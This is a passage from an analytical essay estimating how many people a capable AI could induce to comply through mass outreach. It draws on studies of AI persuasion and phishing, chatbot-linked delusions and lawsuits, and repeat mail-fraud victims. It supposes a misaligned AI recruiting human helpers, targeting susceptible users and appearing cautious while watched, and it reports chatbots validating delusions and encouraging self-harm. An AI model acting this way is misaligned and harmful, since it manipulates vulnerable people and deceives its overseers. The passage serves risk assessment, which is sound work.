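The phone result is a poor guide to outreach on this scale. It comes from one university, and in the most successful calls the caller claimed to be from an office there. Repeating this across thousands of employers would require a suitable local identity for each, which an AI might be able to arrange. The pharmacy result comes from an impersonal advertisement by an unknown sender, so it is a poor guide to more tailored messages. For a simple deception sent to strangers in bulk, a few dozen people per ten million seems the most reasonable guess, but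 it rests on measurements of only two botnets, the more recent from 2019.

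## How much does a capable AI raise the rate?

The rates for strangers come from crude messages, such as a bulk advertisement, a fake postcard or a recorded voice. A current AI model can hold a conversation, answer objections and remember what someone told it yesterday, so people might comply with its requests much more often. Several experiments have tested this by having an AI ask people to do something, and some also had humans make the request. The share of people who complied depends heavily on who took part, so the ratio of the AI's rate to a human's is more likely to hold in other settings.

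### A week of friendly chat

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending. Volunteers were told that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, a human and an AI posing as a human. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's.

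Those percentages amount to about ten people and four people. Equally persuasive partners would produce a gap this large by chance about 3% of the time if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and 18% of the time if nobody installed both. So the result is suggestive, but the gap could have disappeared if a few people had decided differently.

The comparison was also uneven. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. The humans recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app and gave a different reason for installing it, so the apps may explain some of the difference. The volunteers came mainly from a university community and had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Ten of the 32 who enrolled withdrew before the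 end. Counting those ten as refusals would lower the rates to 31% and 12.5% but leave the ratio at 2.5.

The AI may have done better mostly because it was more attentive. Participants sent it 70–80% of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. One called its company "almost addictive". That advantage would matter for the small-share argument, because an AI, unlike a human scammer, can be equally attentive to a million people at once.

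### Signatures

The largest experiments on requests are the petition studies by Hackenburg and colleagues. The first study found a 12.8-point rise in signing. The second, which used newer models and different persuasion strategies, found a rise of 19.7 points. Signing required opening a separate website and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Neither study included human persuaders, so we can't calculate a ratio of AI to human persuasion from them.

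The AI was much less successful with the more tedious request, clicking on a screen to raise money at 3p a click. The small gain of 2.3 clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, about child poverty.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed people's opinions most also got the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second (a perfect match would be 1). With so few data points, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, which supports their conclusion.

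Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions. An AI that is very good at changing minds may be only slightly better than average at getting people to act, so opinion studies are a poor basis for estimating p.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar disconnect with more money at stake. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing it with ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. They rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences between donations was statistically significant. This shows that people can find an AI's advice convincing without changing what they do. It doesn't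 rule out that the AI could have raised donations if it had been instructed to push for them, which it wasn't.

### Donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, an AI asking for donations, or an AI discussing a neutral topic. The fundraising conversations typically lasted about ten minutes. Participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

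Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p, so the AI was about 3.2 times as effective. The ratio is uncertain, mainly because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The conversations were also in text, and canvassers may do better face to face. Still, this study is much stronger evidence than the app study, because it had over a hundred times as many participants and the canvassers were professionals asking for money for a cause they knew well.

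However, the threefold ratio compares amounts of money, whereas p measures how many people comply. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The canvassers' partners gave at least 6.6 pence each on average, and nobody could give more than £1, so at least 6.6% of them must have given something. An increase of 6.0 points on a base of at least 6.6% makes the AI's rate at most 1.9 times the canvassers' rate. The true ratio is probably well below that, because many donors presumably gave less than the full pound. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts by the people who gave.

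The effect also seems to have been temporary. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

### Where the AI had little or no advantage

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. Each person received up to three emails, so the click rate per email was only 4.5%, which is fairly ordinary.

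The study had no human-written emails for comparison, but Carrier Management (2025), which carried a Reuters report on the test, gives a rough benchmark. In 2024, clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent their own employees millions of simulated scam emails, and 5.8% of the emails fooled the recipient. The AI's emails did no better, even though reporters had picked the nine most promising from several dozen. But older volunteers may well behave differently from office workers, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which could have made them more careful.

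*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI with human experts at spear phishing, which is phishing with a message tailored to one person. The study had 101 participants in four groups. Of those sent emails written by AI, 54% clicked on a link, as did 54% of those sent emails written by human experts and 12% of those sent generic phishing emails. If the groups were about equal, each had only about 25 people, so the true ratio of the AI's click rate to the experts' could be anywhere from roughly 0.6 to 1.7.

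The AI's emails and the experts' emails both did 4.5 times as well as the generic ones, so the improvement seems to come from tailoring rather than from any special persuasiveness on the AI's part. This may not matter for mass outreach, because an AI could cheaply write ten million personal emails, while nobody can pay experts to write that many.

Both phishing studies used recruited participants, whereas *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales AI called Javo on ordinary visitors to 100 commercial websites. On 20 of those sites, Javo competed with the site's own human sales staff. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy something, make a booking or become a promising sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with the human staff. Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo, but a tie deserves less suspicion than a large win for the AI would have.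 Many of these visitors were probably already thinking about buying something before the chat, so it had less room to change their decisions.

Debt collection is closer to a request that people would rather refuse. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers and others to human callers. After the first call a borrower answered, the share who repaid that day was 18 percentage points lower with AI callers than with human callers. The AI used technology from around 2021, before ChatGPT, so a current model might close or reverse the gap.

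Choi and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers, but the AIs' success rate fell by about 80% if they began by disclosing that they were AIs. If people still reacted that way, an AI that openly asked for help would do far worse than a human. Javo's result suggests they may not, because Javo introduced itself as an AI and still matched the human staff. People may have become used to chatbots since 2019, or they may care less about who answers their questions when they are already shopping.

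| What people did | AI | Human persuaders | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed an app after a week of chatting | 46% | 18% | 2.5 | Gressel and colleagues |
| Gave part of a £1 bonus (rise in the average gift) | 21.3p | 6.6p | 3.2 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Clicked on a link in a tailored email | 54% | 54% | 1.0 | Heiding and colleagues |
| Bought, booked or became a sales lead after a live chat | 11.26% | 11.20% | 1.0 | Tannenbaum |

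### Why the rates don't apply to strangers

If 46% of ten million strangers complied, more than four million people would install an app. At the rate of the Storm botnet's pharmacy emails, ten million messages would lead to about one attempted purchase. Most of that difference comes from factors other than how persuasive AI is.

The experiments skip the hardest part of outreach, which is getting people's attention. Participants had already agreed to read the messages, and in most of the studies they were paid to do so. By recruiting people this way, the researchers set reach (r) close to 100%, whereas a spammer loses nearly everyone before a conversation starts. In the petition studies, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such captive attention may be hard to get outside a paid survey.

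Visitors in Javo's trial were free to ignore the chat, and only about 8% sent a message, even though a chat button appeared on every page and a greeting popped up on product pages after 25 seconds. Those visitors had chosen to come to the website, so an unknown sender who emails people at home should expect a much lower response rate.

Recruitment probably raises the measured p as well. People in a university study have good reason to think nobody will let them come to harm, and many want to be helpful. A stranger who gets an unexpected message has neither reason to cooperate. Recruitment can also lower the measured p, as it may have among the older volunteers who knew someone was studying their emails, but for friendly requests it most likely makes compliance look more common than it is.

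The requests were also small. The participants gave away pennies the researchers had just handed them, or installed a harmless app. Gressel and colleagues say their 46% doesn't predict how many people would hand over money to a scammer. It is even weaker evidence of how many would knowingly break the law for an AI.

The AI's advantage may depend partly on a captive audience. In the opinion experiments that accompanied the donation study, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. If the same is true of requests, the AI does better partly because people read several long messages from it, which few strangers will do.

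### Multiplying a spam rate by the ratio

The ratio of the AI's rate to the human's avoids some of these problems, because pay, attention and a trusting mood raise both rates and their effects partly cancel. If an AI's compliance rate is three times a human's and the rest of the chain stays the same, the expected number of compliers is also three times as high.

For the pharmacy emails, a ratio of three would raise the expected number of compliers per ten million from 0.8 to 2.4, and the chance of getting at least one from 55% to 91%. For the simple deceptions, which might fool a few dozen people per ten million, it would raise that number to roughly a hundred. The starting rate matters far more than this increase, because uncertainty about spam filters alone changes the estimate of p for the pharmacy emails by a factor of more than a hundred.

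Storm sent a bulk advertisement, so a better multiplier would compare an AI's tailored message with a generic one, whereas the ratio of three compares an AI with a human in conversation. The only such figure here is the 4.5 from the spear phishing study, which would raise the pharmacy's 0.8 to 3.6. However, the 4.5 is based on clicks by people who had signed up for a study, and clicking is much easier than buying.

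A more serious problem is that a ratio measured at high rates may not hold at very low ones. If a human already persuades 54% of people, an AI can't do three times as well, so laboratory studies could understate the AI's advantage. One common correction uses odds, the number of people who comply divided by the number who don't. In the app study the odds were 10 to 12 for the AI and 4 to 18 for the human, which gives a ratio of 3.75 instead of 2.5. When hardly anyone complies, odds and rates are almost the same, so the AI would raise a rate of one in a million to 3.75 in a million.

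The number is much larger if we assume instead that people's willingness to comply follows a bell curve and that everyone above a certain threshold says yes. To get from 18% to 46%, the AI would have to raise everybody's willingness by about 0.8 standard deviations. If the human's rate were one in a million, the same increase would produce about 38 compliers in a million, because far more people are just below the threshold than above it, and a modest push is enough for them.

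This is probably the best argument that a capable AI could get far more out of mass outreach than spammers do. But nobody knows whether willingness follows a bell curve that far from the average, and the estimate of the push's size comes from 22 people. The few who comply with spam may instead be a separate group, such as people who already wanted the drug or misunderstood the message. Hardly anyone might then be just below the threshold, and a better persuader would gain little. The petition studies are consistent with either explanation, since the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters, who may have been nearly willing already.

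For small requests, a multiplier between one and five seems the most reasonable guess, with a small chance that it is much larger. There is very little evidence about large requests. The debt collectors were the only persuaders here who asked people to give up a substantial amount of their own money, and in that experiment the AI did worse than the humans.

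## How often do chatbot users take drastic action at a chatbot's urging?

Experimenters can't ask volunteers to do something that might ruin their lives, so evidence about extreme acts has to come from ordinary chatbot users. Since 2023, some of them have ended marriages, spent their savings, armed themselves or died after long conversations in which a chatbot reportedly encouraged them.

### What the companies have counted

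In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment in a given week. The last column applies those percentages to 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
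| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so the rows overlap. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

These figures don't measure how often users comply, because a user can be manic or suicidal without ChatGPT having asked for anything. The attachment figure is the most relevant to recruitment, since attached users might do something for the chatbot's sake, but it doesn't show how many would.

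Anthropic's study of disempowerment, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring actions. It analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe". The study found severe "reality distortion potential", which includes Claude confirming a user's delusion or making up information, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

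When a conversation scored at least "moderate", the larger model also checked for signs that the harm had happened. It found "actualized action distortion" in 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,600. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues use in their illustration, that rate would mean 18,000 such conversations daily.

The typical action was sending a message. Users sent a love interest, a relative or an ex-partner what Claude had written, then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Most of them had asked Claude for the wording, so they were following advice on a problem of their own rather than doing something for the chatbot.

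The more drastic acts fall under "actualized reality distortion", which the model detected in 0.048% of conversations. These users adopted a false belief that Claude had supported, and some acted on it by ending relationships, moving home, filing documents or confronting supposed conspirators. Others only cancelled a subscription, so the detected rate of life-changing acts must be lower than 0.048%.

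Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, because they can't detect when someone acts on Claude's advice but doesn't mention it later in the conversation. Their first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

### How classifier errors could produce these rates

Both companies relied on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Suppose a share π of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. The classifier catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else. It will then flag

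**s × π + f × (1 − π)**

of all users. If f is 0.1%, the classifier will flag 0.1% of users even when nobody is ill, which is more than OpenAI's entire 0.07%. Unless OpenAI corrected for errors, its false-positive rate must therefore have been 0.07% or less. But a rate of 0.06% would still mean that only about 0.01% of users, or 80,000 people, had real signs. Missed cases push the other way. With no false positives and half the real cases missed, the true share would be 0.14%. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

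OpenAI's figures suggest that its flags aren't just random errors. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the average user sends about 22 a week. If the flagged 0.01% of messages were spread at random, about 0.22% of users would have at least one a week. The actual figure is 0.07% of users, which implies roughly three flagged messages per flagged user, so the flags cluster in particular people. Some of them may be ill, and others may be writing fiction about mental illness.

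In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They checked a classifier's most serious flags by hand. The classifier flagged 133 messages as violent thoughts, but only 82 of those flags were correct. It was more accurate on suicidal thoughts, where 69 of 81 flags were correct.

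The 51 false alarms about violence are at least 0.013% of the users' messages, more than the share of all ChatGPT messages that OpenAI flagged for psychosis or mania. Moore and colleagues' participants were probably harder to classify than most people, since many engaged in role-play. But the false alarms came from a recent model with a strict threshold and instructions that had been revised several times.

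This problem may affect the Anthropic figures less, because a conversation had to pass two tests before it counted as actualized. However, the main check on the ratings was that over 95% fell within one severity level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard for a finding about one conversation in 5,600.

### What hospitals have recorded

Researchers can use doctors' notes to count cases of possible harm without relying on the companies. In Denmark, researchers searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, or about one in 1,400. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that the harm was mainly worse delusions.

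A newer American study found a rate about one-fifth as high. Researchers at Vanderbilt University's medical centre searched records from December 2022 to April 2026. They judged that chatbots had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, about one in 7,700 (reported in Lee, 2026, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, in Korean).

Both studies probably undercount, because a doctor who never asks about chatbots will have nothing about them to record. Both also count worsened symptoms, so a patient could be among the 28 without having done anything drastic.

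### Acts that a chatbot proposed

The cases differ in how much the chatbot contributed. In some it reportedly came up with the act, in others it approved of an idea the user already had, and in others it only supplied information. Many of the details come from lawsuits, in which one side chooses which messages to quote, so most of what follows is allegation.

The clearest case of a chatbot allegedly proposing a drastic act is that of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida whose father sued Google in March 2026. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the father's allegation that Google's chatbot Gemini sent his son to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport. According to Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide*, the complaint says Gavalas drove 90 minutes to a storage facility,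 armed with knives, to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. No truck came, and he went home. The family's lawyers say that Gemini sent him back two days later. He died by suicide soon afterwards. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to crisis support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026).

Two other people made trips because of what a chatbot had told them. In March 2025, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey had a fatal fall while hurrying to catch a train to meet a Meta chatbot persona, which had told him it was real and given him an address in New York. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes a woman who went to meet a soulmate ChatGPT had promised her, but the soulmate never came.

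A BBC investigation in May 2026 suggests that such proposals follow a pattern. The BBC spoke to 14 people who had experienced delusions after using AI. According to Hiru News's reprint, the chatbot often claimed to be sentient and urged the person towards a shared mission, such as founding a company, announcing a scientific breakthrough or protecting the AI from attack. It then advised them on how to succeed. A misaligned AI might try to get people to do something close to that last mission, but these chatbots were probably just continuing a dramatic story.

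### Acts that a chatbot endorsed, or only heard about

More often, the user brings a belief and the chatbot agrees with it. In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, the family of an Alabama woman who died by suicide alleges that ChatGPT told her she was prophetic and not delusional (Dupré, 2026, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*). In August 2025, a former marketing executive in Connecticut killed his mother, whom he suspected of spying on him and poisoning him. ChatGPT had agreed that his suspicions were justified, which falls short of proposing the killing.

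In some cases, it is unclear whether the user acted at the chatbot's urging. OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (2026) records that Adam Hourican, a man in Northern Ireland, armed himself against nonexistent attackers after the chatbot Grok convinced him that he was in danger. Arming himself may have been his own idea.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple allege Gemini "coached" their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plan on a school-issued laptop. The companies dispute some of these accounts. In an earlier case, over the death of a 16-year-old, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

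In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots responded to suicidal thoughts by discouraging self-harm or pointing to outside help 56% of the time, and by encouraging or facilitating self-harm about 10% of the time. When users expressed thoughts of violence towards others, chatbots discouraged them in only 17% of cases and encouraged them in either 17% or 33%. The paper gives both figures for encouragement.

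A third group of cases doesn't count as compliance, because the users already had a plan and used the chatbot to help with it. Police said that the soldier who set off an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look up information. The man behind a shooting at Florida State University that April had also consulted it beforehand.

### A rough rate per user

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has the largest collection of cases. By May 2026 it had gathered 414 from 31 countries. In March the Guardian published a count, quoted by Irish Tech News, that included 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations, six arrests and over $1 million spent on delusional projects.

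About a billion people use chatbots, so 414 cases is one user in 2.4 million. The true number of cases must be much higher, since few people in trouble will find any one support group. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the group had only around 200 members in January.

The Danish records give some idea of how much higher. The psychiatric service that treated those 38 patients covers about 1.4 million residents, so it recorded one possible case of harm per 37,000 residents, about 65 times the Human Line rate. The comparison is crude, because the Danish count includes milder harms and some residents don't use chatbots. But it suggests that a correction factor between 10 and 100 is reasonable.

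| Act | Known cases | Rate with no correction | Rate if 65 times as many occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide or arrest, among Human Line's cases | 21 | 1 in 48 million users | 1 in 730,000 users |
| Trip that a chatbot reportedly prompted | 3 | 1 in 330 million users | 1 in 5 million users |

For a chatbot with 800 million users, the first row would mean between 17 and about 1,100 people. The row probably includes some deaths and arrests that no chatbot encouraged, and it leaves out people who ruined themselves financially or abandoned their families without coming to police attention.

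The second row is closer to what a recruiter would need, but it counts only the three cases described above, and other such trips have surely happened. An armed man sent to an airport by a chatbot is far more likely to make the news than a worsened delusion, though, so a correction of 65 is probably too large for this row. All these rates cover roughly three years of use, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

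### Did the chatbot cause it?

People who are lonely, manic or suicidal may talk to chatbots more than other people do, so some users who come to harm would have done so anyway. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If chatbot users were typical, about 90,000 out of a billion would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would leave behind conversations about suicide.

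It is just as hard to isolate the chatbot's effect in individual cases. The Miami Herald reported that at the time Gavalas fell in love with Gemini, his wife wanted a divorce, he faced a domestic violence charge and the mortgage was going unpaid. In the Vanderbilt records, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing distorted thinking in 18 of the 28 patients and had set off symptoms in only three patients who previously had none.

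Yet prior illness doesn't explain every case. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He contacted several politicians about it. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

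More than 60% of Human Line's members also reported no history of mental illness. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because no one has a history of psychosis before their first episode. In the Vanderbilt study, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode. Some of them might have become ill that year even without a chatbot. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* quotes the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, who says that people without earlier problems typically get into trouble after using a chatbot for hours on end, often instead of sleeping. Lost sleep can itself bring on mania, but it can also be an early symptom of it.

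The recruitment argument depends more on where the idea for the act came from than on what caused the crisis. Gavalas might have broken down that autumn without Gemini. But if his father's account is right, the chatbot gave him the idea of driving to that storage facility, and he would not have gone there otherwise.

### Is the accidental rate a floor?

These cases can be read as a minimum, since a few people took drastic action after talking to Gemini or ChatGPT even though neither was trying to recruit anyone. A chatbot that was trying to recruit people could focus on the most promising users. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual harm were most strongly associated with users treating Claude as an authority or being attached to it, and a chatbot can observe both. A recruiting chatbot could also send people to places where they could act.

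Companies have been making their chatbots safer, which lowers the rate at which chatbots accidentally prompt drastic action, but not necessarily the rate if an AI were trying to. Where Moore and colleagues could identify the model, most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. In a test of five models with a simulated delusional user, reported by 404 Media, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest and grew more cautious as the conversation went on, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. An AI trying to recruit helpers would have no reason to stay as cautious as its developers had trained it to be, though it might have to appear cautious while they were watching.

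The opposing view is that a recruiter should expect less than the accidental rate, because the rates above count any drastic act and a recruiter needs a particular one. Someone who will confront a neighbour over an imagined plot won't necessarily rent a server. The people involved were also often in crisis, which attracts attention from families, doctors and police, and it is doubtful that they could carry out a task well.

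An AI trying to recruit users might also have less influence than these chatbots, which influenced people mostly by agreeing with them. Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion usually came from Claude validating what users already believed, and that outright fabrication was rare. Users wanted confirmation and built on it when they got it. An AI with its own goals would eventually have to ask for something that didn't fit what the user believed, and the user might then stop listening.

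This second reading seems more convincing for specific requests, and the first for extreme behaviour in general. Even the lower rates in the table show that some people will do something extreme after talking to a chatbot that has no plan. The rates don't show that anyone would do a useful job for a chatbot, and the three trips are the closest thing to evidence that somebody might. Gavalas and the woman waiting for her soulmate both went where they thought they had to go, but their trips achieved nothing because the truck and the soulmate were made up.

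## Is compliance concentrated in a few very susceptible people?

If one person in 10,000 does what an AI asks, everyone might have the same tiny chance of saying yes, or a few people might say yes quite often while nearly everyone else always refuses. A single request gets the same number of compliers either way, but the difference matters once the AI asks again. The best evidence comes from mail fraud, because some scammers kept careful records of who paid them and how often.

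### The scammers' customer databases

The US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes committed by mail, seized the customer databases of four scams that operated between 1999 and 2018. Two sold psychic readings, and the other two told people they had won a prize or lottery and had to pay to collect it. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, linked the four databases and found 1,383,755 Americans who had made 11,870,085 payments, worth $347 million.

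| Payments made | Share of victims | Average total loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | $22 | 3% |
| 2–20 | 53% | about $160 | 35% |
| More than 20 | 9% | $1,771 | 62% |

This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total. The people in the bottom row paid 59 times on average. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021), an early analysis of the same records, found that the 10,000 most frequent payers had each paid between 82 and 562 times.

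Frequent payers lost more mainly because they paid more often. The average payment to the prize scams stayed between $22 and $25 however many times someone had paid before. For the psychic scams, it rose from $20 for the first payment to $32 for the second, but only to about $37 after many more.

Chance alone can't explain this pattern. If all 1.38 million victims had been equally likely to pay at any moment, only about one in 600 would have paid just once, and about one in 4,000 would have paid more than 20 times. In fact, 38% paid just once and 9% paid more than 20 times.

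Age explains only a little of the difference between people who paid once and people who paid 59 times. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025), people in their 80s made up fewer than 15% of victims but accounted for nearly 30% of losses. Compared with victims in their 50s, those in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again, and those aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely.

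The records show payments but not unanswered letters, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from them. Older people may have paid more often simply because they received more letters. Someone who paid 59 times may have answered almost every letter or ignored thousands.

Victims seem more likely to ignore most of the letters they receive. Langton and colleagues interviewed three former victims and two adult children of victims, and most described getting three to five scam letters every day, or over 1,000 a year. Someone who paid every 20 days would make about 18 payments a year, and so answer fewer than 2% of those letters. Payments to other scammers would raise this figure, but even very loyal victims may refuse most letters.

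### Susceptible all along, or changed by paying

On average, 201 days passed between a victim's first and second payments. After the twentieth payment, the average gap was only 20 days. Paying may have gradually become a habit, but there are at least two other explanations.

One is that the scammers wrote more often to people who paid. Langton and colleagues describe how a payment put the victim's name on a "suckers list", which scammers traded, rented and sold to one another. One former victim recalled that a scammer stopped writing after one or two letters went unanswered.

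The other explanation is that only frequent payers reach a twenty-first payment. Someone who paid every 201 days would need 32 years to make 59 payments, and none of these scams lasted even 20 years. The average gap between payments would therefore shrink even if nobody changed their pace. *Exploring Theories of Victimization Using a Mathematical Model of Burglary* (Pitcher and Johnson, 2011) discusses a similar problem with burglary, where pooling homes with different lasting risks can make it look as if one burglary raises the risk of another. Comparing each victim's early gaps with their later ones would avoid this problem.

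Criminologists call the two possible causes of repeat victimisation "flags" and "boosts", terms that *Repeat Personal Victimization* (Tseloni and Pease, 2003) uses for crime in general. The first payment is a flag if it reveals an existing susceptibility, and a boost if it makes another payment more likely.

A boost can work in two ways. Being on a suckers list brings more letters, which gives a person more chances to comply without making them more willing to answer each one. Paying may also make the person more willing to pay again. One victim admitted suspecting fraud but enjoyed daydreaming about the winnings so much that they kept paying.

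### Ten million people, asked ten times

Suppose an AI makes the same request to ten million people, and one in 10,000 complies on the first approach. The table compares three reasons for that rate and shows why the cause matters. If the AI asks one person k times and their probability of complying, p, stays fixed, the chance that they comply at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula used earlier for getting at least one complier.

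| | Equal: everyone has a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Concentrated: 1 person in 1,000 has a rate of 10%, and the rest never comply | Boost: everyone starts at 1 in 10,000, but complying once raises the rate to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who comply on the first approach | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those people who comply on the second | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| New compliers on the tenth approach | 1,000 | 390 | 1,000 |
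| Different people after 10 approaches | 10,000 | 6,500 | 10,000 |
| Different people after 100 approaches | 99,500 | 10,000 | 99,500 |

If susceptibility is concentrated, only 10,000 people can ever comply. Ten approaches still produce 10,000 acts of compliance in total, but many come from people who have complied before.

Asking the first 1,000 compliers again would show whether everyone is equally susceptible, but it wouldn't distinguish concentrated susceptibility from a boost, because one in ten would comply in either case. To distinguish them, researchers could keep approaching everyone and count how many new people comply each time. If susceptibility is concentrated, that number will fall as fewer susceptible people are left.

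This works only if everyone keeps getting the same number of approaches, which scammers avoid. A cleaner test of a boost would be to take a random sample of past victims off the lists and see how often they answer the letters that still arrive.

### Evidence on flags and boosts

Fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff are closer to the right conditions, because clicking on one doesn't put anyone on a suckers list. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 such tests on 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked in one test clicked in their next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't.

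After adjusting for lasting differences between employees, Hydari and colleagues estimated that an earlier click itself raised the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that those lasting differences explain most repeat clicking. That is convincing near the lower estimate, but at the upper one the earlier click would account for about two-thirds of the raw gap. Each click also led to a training page, which fraud victims don't get, so the study measured the combined effect of clicking and being trained.

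Research on other kinds of victimisation doesn't settle the question. In *It Happened Again*, Snyder and Golladay used a survey of financial fraud and found some support for boosts, where being victimised once raises the risk of being victimised again, and less for lasting differences in risk between people. *Differential Vulnerability*, a paper on repeat victimisation more generally, reports that empirical studies find both effects.

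The pattern can last for years. Between July 2021 and January 2023, postal inspectors intercepted mail-fraud payments from 2,857 identifiable addresses. Langton and colleagues found that 2,000 of these (70%) were already in the seized databases, which ended in 2018. Those databases cover about one American adult in 180, so perhaps 1% of an unrelated set of addresses would have appeared in them.

Either many of these people had stayed susceptible for years, or their addresses had stayed on the lists. The overlap may also be unusually high, because two later batches of addresses differed substantially from the first.

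Langton and colleagues used the first batch for a randomised trial. Of the 766 households that received no warning, 28.6% sent money to another scam within four months. The rate was 26.2% among households sent a warning letter from the Postal Inspection Service, a difference that could easily be chance. A series of mailings lowered the rate from 28.6% to 23.5%, a relative reduction of 18%, though DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024) give the reduction as 22.4% in *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*.

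Repeat payers can change, but repeated official warnings stopped only about one in five of those who would otherwise have paid. The trial doesn't show that earlier payments made them more susceptible, because warnings could work just as well on people who had always been susceptible.

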